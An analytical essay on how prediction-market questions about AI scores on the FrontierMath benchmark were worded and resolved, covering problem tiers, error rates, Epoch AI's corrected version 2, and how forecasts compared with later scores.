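The other trader, bens, saw no reason to trust laboratories' own figures. He said they had strong incentives to report only the benchmarks that suited them, to test repeatedly and publish the best result, and to train on reconstructions of private test questions. He also argued that scores are useful only for comparing models tested in the same way. As an example, he said that if he took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, with unlimited time, internet access and ten tries, his score would not be comparable with anyone else's.

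Bayesian answered that bens was mixing up two things. One is taking a test ten times and discarding the nine worst results, which he considered statistical malpractice and was about 95% sure OpenAI had not done. The other is giving a system far more time to think. He thought people would increasingly care about what whole systems can do, and said the AI results at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad had all relied on scaffolds of several cooperating agents. He also pointed out that if a laboratory had tuned its model on reconstructed questions, Epoch AI's score for that model would be inflated as well.

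bens is right about comparability. A chart that places OpenAI's 32% for o3-mini beside Epoch AI's scores for other models would mislead people. But the survey asked for the best performance by any AI system, so a fair comparison between models was not what it had to settle. The rules support Bayesian on scaffolds.

Neither trader brought up the cost condition, which was the most likely reason for AI Digest to reject the score. Lifland's line for human costs, extended to 32%, gives a limit of about $1,940 per problem. If o3-mini's output cost about $4 per million tokens, OpenAI could have used up to 485 million tokens on each problem within that limit. Bayesian suggested that a laboratory might run 10,000 copies of a model. At 100,000 tokens each, that would cost about $4,000 per problem, which is over the limit, but 1,000 copies would cost $400. The 32% would therefore probably have met the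 cost condition unless OpenAI used a very large number of attempts.

A resolver could still have objected that the system did not meet the rules' requirement to operate "within realistic deployment constraints". Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI was fairly sure that the public could not get such a performance out of o3-mini. But AI Digest never defined "realistic deployment constraints" beyond the conditions on unfair advantage and cost, and the phrase would have been a weak basis for rejecting a cheap system.

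AI Digest settled the survey at 40.7%, a score Epoch AI had measured itself, and so did not have to decide whether to count the disputed, lower figure of 32%. Epoch AI's score raised few of the doubts that surrounded OpenAI's figures, because Epoch AI limited submissions and tokens. Epoch AI also publishes logs of its runs on the public problems, so outsiders can see the settings. The result confirmed the band on which Manifold had closed its first market.

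### How other questions define a valid score

Matthew Barnett's Manifold market *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2028?*, which several other markets copied, accepts a score from "any fully-automated computer method" if a credible report supports it, and a blog post is enough. A note from 21 December 2024, the day after the o3 announcement, adds that there is no limit on how much computing a system may use. The market has no cost condition like AI Digest's, so a resolver does not need to know what a developer spent.

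Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money, relied mainly on Epoch AI to resolve its FrontierMath questions. Struct, a site with data on such markets, lists a Polymarket question on whether a model would reach 90% by the end of 2025. The question's primary source is information from Epoch AI, but "a consensus of credible reporting may also be used". Polymarket's question about Gemini 3 relies only on Epoch AI's leaderboard for Tiers 1–3.

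These wordings give different results for o3. At the end of December 2024, its only score was from OpenAI. By the end of April 2025, Epoch AI had also scored the released version.

| Wording | o3's score, end of December 2024 | o3's score, end of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest: within the human budget | 24% (16% on Lifland's first guess) | 24%, unconfirmed |
| Barnett: any credible report, no spending limit | 25.2% | 25.2% |
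| Polymarket: Epoch AI, or a consensus of credible reporting | probably 25.2% | probably about 10% |
| Polymarket on Gemini 3: Epoch AI's leaderboard only | no score | about 10% |

If each question had asked whether o3 scored above 20%, only the leaderboard wording would have clearly failed to give a Yes in December. In April, Barnett's wording and AI Digest's estimate would still have given a Yes, while both Polymarket wordings would probably have given a No. AI Digest still listed 24% on 8 May, almost three weeks after Epoch AI published its measurement. This was somewhat justified, because the released model's weak score did not show that the preview had never reached 24%.

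Polymarket's first wording is the hardest to apply, because "may also be used" does not settle how to resolve the market when Epoch AI and the press differ. By late April the press was reporting both numbers. Dataconomy (2025) reported Epoch AI's 10% alongside Mark Chen's claim of more than 25%, and Crouse placed o3 third on Epoch AI's list. Reporters agreed on what each organisation had found, but that is not a consensus on o3's score.

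Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses a similar problem with a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would lose power. That market also relied on a consensus of credible reporting. Its definition of losing power included being prevented from carrying out his duties, which, read literally, might have covered being stuck in a lift for half an hour. Kalshi has a staff member with good judgement decide such cases, while its rival Polymarket has a much more complicated procedure. The blog argues that with thousands of markets settling every month, at least one is likely to depend on an edge case like this.

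The wording made no difference to Polymarket's 90% question, since the best score of 2025 was below 45%, but it mattered a lot at 30%. Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* used Barnett's wording, so OpenAI's figure for o3-mini was enough to settle it in January 2025. If only Epoch AI's scores had counted, the question would have stayed open until Gemini 3 Pro's result late in the year.

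Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?* was about the highest public score that a rough consensus of AI experts accepted. Its creator ruled that a system could run for a week or more but had to work under realistic deployment constraints. These rules are compatible only if a week of computing is realistic. The background text wrongly describes FrontierMath as competition problems, including some from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

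Oddly, the rules of that market could also have produced a lower result with a new score than with none. They count scores achieved during 2025 and fall back on o3's 25.2% from December 2024 only if nobody reports a new score. If Epoch AI's 10% for o3 had been the only new result of the year, a literal reading would have settled the question at 10%.

Bayesian had to make the same choice in his own markets, where a trader asked whether he would accept laboratories' scores, possibly with unlimited test-time compute, or only those from Epoch AI's standard test. He answered on Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* that credible reports count even if the developer used a different scaffold or more test-time compute. He had copied Barnett's rules but changed "any fully-automated computer method" to "any AI model". Taken literally, the new wording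 could exclude a group of cooperating models, but his answer refers to an "AI system".

Bayesian was less certain about how to decide which model held the record. In Manifold's *What will be true of the SOTA AI on the FrontierMath benchmark*, traders bet on properties of the best system at the end of 2025, such as who had developed it. In November, Bayesian realised that Epoch AI's tests and the highest reported scores might point to different models. One trader had assumed that the highest reported score would count in all of Bayesian's markets. Bayesian said that if the answer was unclear, he would ask someone uninvolved to guess which model was really the best. On 1 January 2026 the market resolved to a model from OpenAI's GPT series.

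## Which problems count: tiers, subsets and the corrected version of 2026

A FrontierMath score is the share of a set of problems that a model solves, and Epoch AI changed the set several times after the first forecast questions opened. It enlarged the base set until February 2025, added a harder tier in mid-2025, and corrected or removed 42% of the problems in June 2026. Most forecast questions specified only "FrontierMath", so the people resolving them had to decide which problems that meant.

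### The three tiers of the base set

Tier 1 problems are undergraduate or hard competition problems that take a strong mathematician several hours. Tier 2 problems are graduate-level and take a specialist a day or more. Tier 3 problems are like small research projects and take several days. The mathematicians who wrote the problems also rated each one by the background a solver needs (from 1 for high school to 5 for current research), the time an expert would take to find the central idea, and the time needed to carry it out. Elliot Glazer and colleagues describe these ratings in the 2024 paper that introduced FrontierMath.

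These ratings are judgements of how hard the problems are for humans. A problem can count as research-level because it depends on a theorem that few people know, even if someone who knows the theorem would need hardly any new ideas to solve it. Language models know more mathematics than any single mathematician, so such problems may be easier for them than the tier suggests.

Soon after OpenAI announced o3, Glazer said that about 25% of the problems were in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad or an undergraduate course, 50% were like graduate qualifying exams, and 25% were the kind an early-career researcher would meet. This made the benchmark sound much less forbidding than the launch publicity had. According to AI World, the Fields medallists Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers were describing Tier 3 when they called the problems exceptionally challenging, but their comments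 helped give many people the impression that the whole benchmark was research mathematics.

Glazer's remark affected prices too. In Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?*, a trader who bought Yes at 75% complained that "only a quarter of the problems are actually frontier". Glazer's figures described the November 2024 version, and that share was out of date once Epoch AI finished the base set in February 2025, with 20% of the problems in Tier 1, 40% in Tier 2 and 40% in Tier 3.

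The Epoch AI writer who thought 75% was a reasonable forecast in May 2025 had also used the old shares for Tiers 1 and 2. With the completed set's shares, his forecast would have been 20 + 40 = 60%, and he would have missed by 19 points instead of 34.

### What a headline score can hide

Suppose three systems each score 40% on the completed base set. They could still differ a great deal in what they can solve, and they would not have tied on the December 2024 mix:

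| Solved in Tiers 1, 2 and 3 | Score on the completed set (20/40/40) | Score on the December 2024 mix (25/50/25) |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 50%, 0% | 40% | 50% |
| 80%, 40%, 20% | 40% | 45% |
| 40%, 40%, 40% | 40% | 40% |

Real results vary in this way. OpenAI's run of o3-mini was close to the bottom row, while Epoch AI's run of the same model was more like the rows above it. A forecaster who wants to know whether AI is getting better at research mathematics needs the Tier 3 figure, but most questions covered only the total.

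*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* gives two possible explanations for a hypothetical new model scoring 60%, but no way to tell which is right. The model might have improved only a little at the kind of mathematics that needs proofs. Or o3-mini might already have solved the problems that happened to be easy for AI, in which case the new model had started doing something much cleverer. A contributor to the benchmark agreed, and found it hard to get a sense of what 30%, 60% or 85% would mean.

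Breaking scores down by tier doesn't entirely solve this. In Epoch AI's competition at MIT, 70% of the 23 questions came from Tier 3, so the set was harder than the full benchmark. The average team solved 19% of the questions, 35% were solved by at least one team, and OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%. Epoch AI then reweighted the results to match the tier shares of the full benchmark, which raised them to about 30%, 52% and 37%.

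But o4-mini scored 19% on the full benchmark, about half of the reweighted estimate. Epoch AI suggests that the competition's Tier 1 and Tier 2 questions may have been easy for their tiers. The sample was also tiny, with only three questions from Tier 2, so each of those was worth 13 points after reweighting. Converting OpenAI's December 2024 score for o3, from an older set of 180 problems, into a score on the completed set poses the same difficulty.

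### Tier 4 and the questions that came before it

Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025. It has 50 problems, most of them written by professors and postdoctoral researchers, and Epoch AI says they can take experts weeks to solve. Two are public and the other 48 make up the test. o4-mini had the best score on launch day, 6.25%. AI World reported two weeks later that Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 had solved none. It also quoted Igor Pak, a mathematician at UCLA, who expected AI to solve some of the benchmark's problems within five or ten years and thought others might take fifty.

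Progress was much faster than that. Before October 2025, AI systems had collectively solved eight of the 48 problems at least once. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro in 2026, the count was 20.

Half a year before Tier 4 came out, Eric Neyman, the Manifold trader who had asked how AI Digest would settle its survey, posted on all the FrontierMath markets to ask what would happen if Epoch AI made Tier 4 part of the official benchmark. He thought it fairest to use the original benchmark, "modulo small tweaks/corrections", but wasn't sure Epoch AI would publish separate scores for the old and new problems.

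Adding Tier 4 would have made high thresholds harder to reach. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 145 of 290 private problems in the base set and 18 of 48 in Tier 4, so its combined score would have been 163 out of 338, or 48%, instead of 50%. The difference would be larger for a system that solved 90% of the base set but did no better on Tier 4 than GPT-5.4 Pro. Its combined score would be about 82.5%, so it would pass an 85% threshold only if Tier 4 were excluded.

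Bayesian, who runs the markets on scores of 80% and 85% before 2027, replied to Neyman that only the original benchmark counted. Manifold added a note dated 21 December 2024 that this would hold "even if new tiers or problems are added". In February 2026 another trader asked the same question about the 80% market, and Bayesian answered that it covered Tiers 1–3 because he had created it before Tier 4 existed. Neyman's worry about separate scores proved unnecessary, because Epoch AI has always reported Tier 4 on its own. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) also separates Tier 4, counting 350 problems in the benchmark but charting only the 300 in Tiers 1–3.

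Read literally, the December 2024 note excludes part of the base set as well as Tier 4. FrontierMath had 197 problems at that time, and the hundred or so that Epoch AI added to the base set over the next ten weeks are also "new problems". But Epoch AI published its scores for the completed set, so a resolver who counted only the December problems would have had no score to use.

### Estimates of the error rate

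When FrontierMath launched, Epoch AI put the error rate at about 1 in 20. Glazer and colleagues report what second reviewers found in a sample of 35 problems:

- Two had a wrong reference answer.
- Six lacked an assumption that the solution needed.
- Two were too easy to guess.

Two wrong answers out of 35 is 5.7%, but a sample this small is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 19%. Counting the missing assumptions as errors too raises the sample's rate to 23%, if no problem had both faults.

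In October 2025, Epoch AI gave its launch estimate of the error rate as 7%, counting fatal ambiguities as well as faulty answers and checking scripts. By then it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but it assumed 10% in its calculations to be safe. On Manifold, a trader called Bayesian had also mentioned a reported 10% error rate, and another trader, who wasn't aware of any audit, asked him where he had seen it.

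Epoch AI was still correcting errors in January 2026, when it fixed two Tier 4 problems. One error was in the grading program, so staff could regrade old answers. The other was in the problem statement, so they reran every model that had scored over 10% on the tier. GPT-5.2 Pro got both problems right, and together they are worth about 4 percentage points on the 48-problem set.

At the same time, Epoch AI corrected a public problem in the base set. Several models had been giving the answer 281718171540, which was right for the problem as stated but not for the one its author intended, so they got no credit.

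Then Epoch AI used AI to help review every problem. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them and that it believed most of the flags were valid. Human reviewers checked the results over the next month, and the share went up. Epoch AI released version 2 on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the numbers behind the 42%:

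| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors | Problems in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

Epoch AI removed 14% of Tier 4 but less than 2% of the base set, so faults in the research-level problems seem to have been much harder to repair.

The early estimates were so low partly because they counted different things. The 5% at launch covered wrong answers, while the 42% covers every error serious enough to need a correction. The 2% in October 2025 counted only errors that someone had noticed and Epoch AI hadn't yet fixed. Few people outside Epoch AI and OpenAI could read the problems, and the first public sample kept its nonsensical formula for four months even though anyone could read it.

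### What faulty problems do to a threshold

Suppose that on a share u of the problems the checking script rejects a correct answer. A perfect mathematician then scores 1 − u, and a system that has to reach a threshold T needs to solve a share T / (1 − u) of the sound problems. For the two thresholds that forecasters used most in the upper range, this gives:

| Problems that reject a correct answer | Needed on the sound problems to reach 85% | Needed to reach 90% |
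|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89% | 95% |
| 10% | 94% | 100% |
| 15% | 100% | impossible |
| 42% | impossible | impossible |

One trader took Epoch AI's 5% and concluded that passing 85% would require about 90% on the sound problems, which he considered basically expert level. Another, Bayesian, used 10% and thought a score above 90% was almost impossible. He wanted to open a separate market on whether an AI would solve 85% of the solvable problems.

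The last row exaggerates the effect, because a model can often get credit for a faulty problem. If the problem leaves out an assumption that most mathematicians would make, a model will probably make it too and reach the expected answer. For the faulty public sample on Artin's conjecture, the problem's author wrote that, from what he had heard, models seemed to understand what he had meant.

So u was smaller than 42%, but it could still have been large enough to rule out high scores. In the base set 43% of the problems had errors. If just over a third of those rejected a correct answer, u was above 15% and no honest solver could have reached 85%. If a little under a quarter did, none could have reached 90%. A system could score higher than 1 − u only by repeating the problem writers' mistakes or by having seen the wrong answers, so a very high score on version 1 would have been reason to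 suspect contamination.

The errors mattered much less for lower thresholds. The score of 40.7% that settled AI Digest's survey was far from any such limit, but it was probably lower than the same model would have scored on sound problems. Corrections in 2025 could easily have moved it up a band on Manifold.

### The October 2025 analysis

By October 2025, Epoch AI had counted 165 private problems, or 57% of the base set, as solved at least once across 127 runs. The best single run at the time scored 29%.

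Epoch AI then estimated how many more the same models would solve with unlimited attempts. If the share solved at least once grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts, as some earlier research suggested, it would eventually approach 100%. Epoch AI found slower growth. Each doubling of the attempts added about one point less than the doubling before it, so the gains would soon run out. The 70% ceiling comes from adding up what was left:

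- All the runs together had solved 57%.
- More runs of GPT-5 and of ChatGPT Agent might add 7 points between them.
- More runs of all the other models might add another 6. Epoch AI had no good data for these and assumed that they had as much left to gain as ChatGPT Agent.

Epoch AI assumed each time that the additional problems would not overlap, so 70% is a generous estimate of what the models could do. It attributed 10 of the other 30 percentage points to errors and judged the remaining 20% of the problems out of reach.

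As a check, Epoch AI had GPT-5 try ten problems that no model had solved another 100 times each, and it solved none. Epoch AI points out that this test cannot distinguish problems the model can't solve from problems it would solve very rarely. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time, it succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts and needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

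The 2026 audit suggests another reason for those failures. Even if all ten public problems were among the corrected ones, at most 172 of the 290 private problems were free of errors. If models could get credit only for error-free problems, together they would have solved at least 165 of those 172, which is hard to believe when the best model solved 29% in a single run. Some of the 165 must have been faulty problems that models got credit for.

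But the unsolved problems probably included a large share of the faulty ones. If models had got credit at least once for a third of the faulty problems, about 80 of the 125 unsolved problems would have been faulty, as would six or seven of the ten that GPT-5 tried 100 more times. Many of the problems that Epoch AI judged too hard for the models may therefore have been impossible for any solver to get right.

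Traders used the 70% figure in ways the analysis didn't support. For example, one who bought No in the 80% market with about nine months left argued that current architectures plateau around 70% and that 80% would need a qualitative leap. Epoch AI's estimate covered repeated runs of a particular collection of models from 2025, not what the next models could do. The trader also gave the best score as 29%, although Gemini 3 Pro had scored 38% before the end of 2025.

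### How far the correction moved scores

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced version 2 and reported that the ranking of the models was similar and that scores were "higher across the board". It gives scores for only one model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4), and doesn't compare them with version 1.

GPT-5.4 Pro, whose version 1 scores were 50% on the base set and 38% on Tier 4, can show how large the change might be. Let s be the share it solves of sound problems and q the share of faulty ones for which it got credit. On the base set,

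$$0.57\,s + 0.43\,q = 0.50$$

If the corrected problems are as hard as the others, the model's score on version 2 should be about s. The same reasoning applies to Tier 4, where 38% of the problems had errors.

| Credit on faulty problems (q) | Estimated version 2 score, Tiers 1–3 | Estimated version 2 score, Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87% | 60% |
| 12.5% | 78% | 53% |
| 25% | 69% | 45% |

These are estimates, and the true values could lie outside the table if GPT-5.4 Pro did nearly as well on faulty problems as on sound ones. By these estimates, the correction alone could add 20 points or more to a model's score. If Claude Fable 5 had got no credit for faulty problems, the reverse calculation puts its version 1 score at only about 50%, the same as GPT-5.4 Pro's.

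The jump in the base-set record from 50% to 87% therefore can't be read as a measure of progress, though part of it is certainly real, since Epoch AI still ranks Fable 5 first. Fable 5 solved about 248 of the 285 private problems in version 2, but at most 172 of the 285 had been sound before, so at least 75 of its correct answers were to problems that Epoch AI had just repaired.

### Which questions cover version 2

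Claude Fable 5's score of 87% passes both the 80% and 85% thresholds of Bayesian's markets for 2026. His rulings settled whether Tier 4 counted, but they contain nothing about corrections to the old problems.

| Wording | Tier 4 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Only the original FrontierMath benchmark" (85% before 2027) | Excluded | Open |
| The same, with the later note "Tiers 1-3 only" (80% before 2027) | Excluded | Probably covered, since Epoch AI kept the name |
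| Whatever Epoch AI lists on its page or leaderboard | Depends on the section named | Covered from 12 June 2026 |
| A stated size, such as the 300 problems in Our World in Data's definition | Excluded | Not covered, if one takes the number literally |

The case for counting version 2 is that it contains the problems as they were originally intended. Most of the problems are the same, Epoch AI now labels version 1 "old", and Neyman's December 2024 suggestion explicitly allowed for corrections.

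Neyman, however, had written "small" corrections, and 42% of the problems is a lot. People had also traded on the errors. Someone who bought No at 85% because a tenth of the problems seemed to be broken had made a sensible bet about version 1, and would lose it because Epoch AI repaired the problems. Bayesian had raised this point when he proposed a separate market on solvable problems, and version 2 comes close to turning his original question into that one. He reserved discretion over which results are valid, so the decision is his.

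## Forecasts for 2026 and later, and the scores that followed

At the start of 2026 the best FrontierMath score was 40.7% on Tiers 1–3 and 19% on Tier 4. In September OpenAI reported 97.6% on Tier 4 for GPT-6 Astra. Hardly anyone who forecast scores for the end of 2026, or even for 2030, expected them to rise so fast. But Epoch AI replaced the problem set with version 2 in June, and some forecasts that look far too low against version 2 scores would look about right, or too high, against version 1 scores.

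### The record from January to September

The table gives the best published score at each step. Epoch AI measured the scores except where noted. Version 1 had 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and 48 in Tier 4, and version 2 has 285 and 41.

| Date in 2026 | Version | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 1 | 40.7% | 19% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| January | 1 | 40.7% | 31% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
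| Before mid-May | 1 | 50% (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 38% (GPT-5.4 Pro) |
| Mid-May | 1 | 52.4% (GPT-5.5 Pro, tester unclear) | 48% (Google's claim for its AI co-mathematician) |
| 12 June | 2 | 87% (Claude Fable 5) | 88% (Claude Fable 5) |
| 3 September | 2 | not in OpenAI's table | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's figure) |

GPT-5.2 Pro's run was in January 2026, so the Tier 4 record at the end of 2025 was still 19%. That was in the range that traders in Manifold's Tier 4 market had thought most likely two months earlier.

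The mid-May row rests on weaker evidence than the others. The market summary on Polymarket's *AI model scores 90% on FrontierMath benchmark before 2027* lists scores of 52.4% for GPT-5.5 Pro and 51.7% for GPT-5.5 but doesn't identify who ran the tests. These scores match 152 and 150 correct answers out of 290, so they probably come from the full private set, which both Epoch AI and OpenAI can run. Google's 48% matches 23 problems out of 48. Tech Jacks Solutions' *FrontierMath Tier 4 and the Verification Gap* classed it as a vendor claim not yet independently confirmed. But Google has no copy of the private problems, so Epoch AI presumably had some part in the test.

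GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% means it answered 40 of 41 problems correctly. OpenAI notes under its table that the scores are the highest each model got at any effort setting, which gives a model several chances at a lucky run. That can hardly explain a four-problem lead over Fable 5. Epoch AI's *AI in math* also ranks Astra first in mathematics, on an index that combines several benchmarks.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for December

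Ajeya Cotra, who had answered AI Digest's survey a week before the o3 announcement, published new forecasts for the end of 31 December on her blog Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. She based her FrontierMath forecast on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines 37 benchmarks into one score per model. Gemini 3 Pro then had the top score, 154. The top score had recently been rising by 15.5 points a year, so her median forecast for it in December was 169.

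An index value implies a score on each benchmark in the index. She read 169 as implying about 85% on Tiers 1–3, but lowered that to "maybe 80%" because she expected progress to slow as scores approached the maximum. For Tier 4 she accepted whatever score the index would imply and gave no percentage.

Fable 5 passed both figures in June, more than six months early, although the index has stayed close to her path. Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra 166 in mid-September, and steady growth of 15.5 points a year from January would have put the index at about 164.

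One possible reason is that models improved faster at mathematics than at other things. Astra scores 170 on the mathematics-only version of the index, 4 points above its general score, a gap equal to about three months of growth. When Fable 5 reached 87%, however, the trend was at about 160, some 9 points below the level Cotra had matched with 85%. Epoch AI had also found in May that Anthropic's models tended to do worse in mathematics than their general scores suggested, although the gap seemed to be narrowing.

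Correcting the problems probably accounts for much of the rest. Cotra converted the index to a score using results on version 1, where 43% of the Tiers 1–3 problems had errors. It might have been impossible for any model to score 85% on that set, however high its index. Her forecast, though too low for version 2, was therefore quite possibly too high for version 1.

### Forecasts for 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues published the first results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* in November 2025. The median expert expected a score of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. About 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of at least 90% on Tiers 1–3, a score the institute called saturation. Superforecasters, people with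 a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly agreed with the experts across the survey's questions but expected slightly less progress.

On version 2, Fable 5's score passed the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030 seven months after publication and four and a half years early, so that forecast was too low whatever later models score. On version 1, GPT-5.5 Pro's 52.4% passed the public's forecast but fell well short of the experts'. The experts may also prove too pessimistic about version 1, but few people have a reason to keep testing models on problems that Epoch AI has withdrawn.

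The survey's report describes FrontierMath as problems like those "a math PhD student might spend several days solving". That description fits Tier 3 much better than the undergraduate problems in Tier 1. Experts who pictured such problems would have had a reason to guess low even without knowing about the errors.

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* argued that later models are more likely to reliably solve a problem that some model has already solved even once. At that point, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, while the best single run had reached 29%. The analysis gave no date for any score. Seven months later, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52.4% in one test.

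The same thing happened on Tier 4. In January, after GPT-5.2 Pro's run, all systems together had solved 17 of the 48 problems, or 35%. A few months later GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 by itself. As long as the problems stayed the same, the pooled share was a good forecast of a single model's score about half a year later. It stopped being useful once the problems were corrected, since Fable 5's 87% on version 2 is far above both the 57% and the 70% ceiling that Epoch AI had estimated for the models of 2025.

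### Manifold's markets on 80% and 85%

Bayesian created two Manifold markets for the end of 2026, one on a FrontierMath score over 80% and one on a score over 85%. A third, by Matthew Barnett, is on whether AI systems will pass 85% by the end of 2027. The table shows the markets' prices on various dates and how each price would score as a forecast under each outcome.

| Market | Date of copy | Price of Yes | Brier score if Yes | Brier score if No |
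|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80% before 2027 | 29 October 2025 | 41% | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| | 24 March 2026 | 47% | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| | 19 April 2026 | 45% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Over 85% before 2027 | 16 December 2024 | 29% | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| | 17 September 2025 | 33% | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| | 24 November 2025 | 34% | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| | 19 April 2026 | 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Over 85% before 2028 | 12 July 2025 | 58% | 0.18 | 0.34 |
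| | 13 December 2025 | 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The price of the 85% market for 2026 was 29% four days before the o3 announcement and only 35% sixteen months later. Over the same period, the record score rose from 2% to at least 40.7%, but less time was left to reach 85%, which offsets some of that progress.

One trader's large offer may also have held the price up. The trader announced a standing offer to spend 25,000 in play money on Yes at 30%, in a market where all trading up to April 2026 came to about 42,000, according to Manifold. While an offer like that stands, nobody can push the price below 30% without first using it up, so the price can reflect one person's confidence as much as the crowd's.

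Automated accounts, which Manifold marks with a robot icon, placed several of the bets on No that relied on Epoch AI's 70% ceiling. One put the chance at about 20%, and another described the climb from 2% to 40% as "mostly low-hanging fruit". They were wrong about how fast scores could rise on the corrected problems, although nothing published about version 1 contradicts them.

In a copy from 9 May 2026, Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 85% or higher score*, a small market with 11 traders, shows 17% for 2026 and 49% for 2027. Only one answer can pay out, so together these imply a 66% chance of a score of 85% before 2028. Another 4% was still on "before 2026", four months after that date had passed. The 17% was half the price of the same event in Bayesian's larger market three weeks earlier. With so few traders, there was little to gain from correcting either mistake.

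#### How the two markets for 2026 stand

Both of Bayesian's markets were still open on 19 April 2026. Nobody had asked in the comments about a corrected problem set, because Epoch AI didn't announce its review until 11 May. Fable 5's result on 12 June is enough to resolve both markets Yes if version 2 counts.

The next table shows by how much. Its last column gives the share of version 1's faulty problems on which Fable 5 would also have needed credit to reach each threshold, assuming it would solve the same 87% of that version's sound problems.

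| Threshold on Tiers 1–3 | Correct answers needed on version 2 | Fable 5's result, about 248 of 285 | Credit needed on the faulty problems of version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | 229 | passes by 19 | 71% |
| Over 85% | 243 | passes by 5 | 82% |
| 90% or more | 257 | misses by 9 | 94% |

Shares of 71% or more are implausible. If GPT-5.5 Pro could solve even 75% of the sound problems, its 52.4% on version 1 would mean it got credit for only about 22% of the faulty ones. So Fable 5 would almost certainly have missed all three thresholds on version 1, and the outcome of both markets depends on which version is used.

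The 80% market is easier to settle, because Bayesian had already said that it covers Tiers 1–3 and Fable 5 scored well above 80%. In the 85% market, the margin of five problems is about one standard error of the score, but the rules require only a credible report, so a lucky run counts. Holders of No can fairly object that Bayesian limited the question to the original benchmark. Barnett's market has no such clause in the July 2025 copy of its rules, so version 2 fits it better. If version 2 counts, its question was answered a year and a half before the deadline. Manifold's price for Barnett's market was 58% then, which would give the best Brier score in the table of prices.

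Metaculus instead annulled its question on Tier 4 scores before September 2026. A change of problem set halfway through the forecasting period would be an obvious reason.

### Polymarket's question on 90%

Polymarket asked whether a state-of-the-art model would score 90% or more on the "FrontierMath Exam" by 31 December 2026. The question has the same resolution sources as Polymarket's 2025 question. It is the only one in the group on which people bet real money, though not much. Struct's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?* lists trades from the second half of May ranging from 3 cents to about 10 dollars.

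Yes shares cost about 20 to 23 cents in those trades. In late April, Orrery, which tracks Polymarket prices, recorded several drops from between 20 and 24 cents to 17 or 18 cents. By mid-May the price was back at 22.5 cents.

That price followed Epoch AI's notice that its review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The summary on Polymarket mentions the notice as a source of uncertainty. Traders could have drawn a much stronger conclusion from it. If a third of the problems had been impossible to get right, GPT-5.5 Pro's 52.4% would correspond to

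$$\frac{52.4\%}{1 - 1/3} \approx 79\%$$

of the sound ones. A model would then need only 11 more points in seven months to reach 90% on a corrected set, after a gain of about 12 points in the first four and a half months of the year. A price of 22 cents looks low on that reasoning, even allowing for the chance that human reviewers would reject many of the flags or that Polymarket would refuse the new version.

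When version 2 arrived, Fable 5 came close to 90% on every part of it. It missed by one problem on Tier 4, where 37 of 41 would have been enough, and by about nine on Tiers 1–3. GPT-6 Astra then solved 40 of the 41 Tier 4 problems. The question doesn't specify a tier, so the answer depends on which problems make up the "exam":

- If Tier 4 alone can satisfy it, Astra's score means Yes, provided that Epoch AI's information or a consensus of credible reports supports OpenAI's figure.
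- If it means Tiers 1–3, Fable 5's 87% is not enough. Polymarket used that section of Epoch AI's leaderboard for its question about Gemini 3.
- If it means all 326 private problems together, Fable 5 has about 284 right, or 87%. Astra would need 254 of the 285 problems in Tiers 1–3 (89%) to bring its total to 90%.

People normally mean the base set, Tiers 1–3, when they write "FrontierMath" without a tier, so that is the most natural reading. A trader holding Yes shares would therefore want Astra's score on Tiers 1–3, which OpenAI left out of its launch table.

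### The Tier 4 market for 2026

AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026 with a question about Tier 4, which Manifold copied into a market. Under the rules, if Epoch AI releases an updated version of Tier 4 "with comparable difficulty", that version settles the question, which addresses the problem the older markets ran into.

| Best Tier 4 score by 31 December 2026 | 23 February 2026 | 9 May 2026 |
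|---|---|---|
| Under 40% | 5% | 4% |
| 40–50% | 11% | 8% |
| 50–60% | 23% | 15% |
| 60–70% | 26% | 30% |
| 70–80% | 22% | 27% |
| 80–90% | 9% | 12% |
| 90% or more | 4% | 4% |

In February, when the record was 31%, market prices implied a median forecast of about 64%, roughly double the record. By May the median was about 68%. On both dates, traders gave a score of 90% or more only a 4% chance, but Astra scored 97.6%. If that score stands, the May prices have a Brier score of 1.13, worse than the 0.88 from assigning equal probability to each of the market's eight bands.

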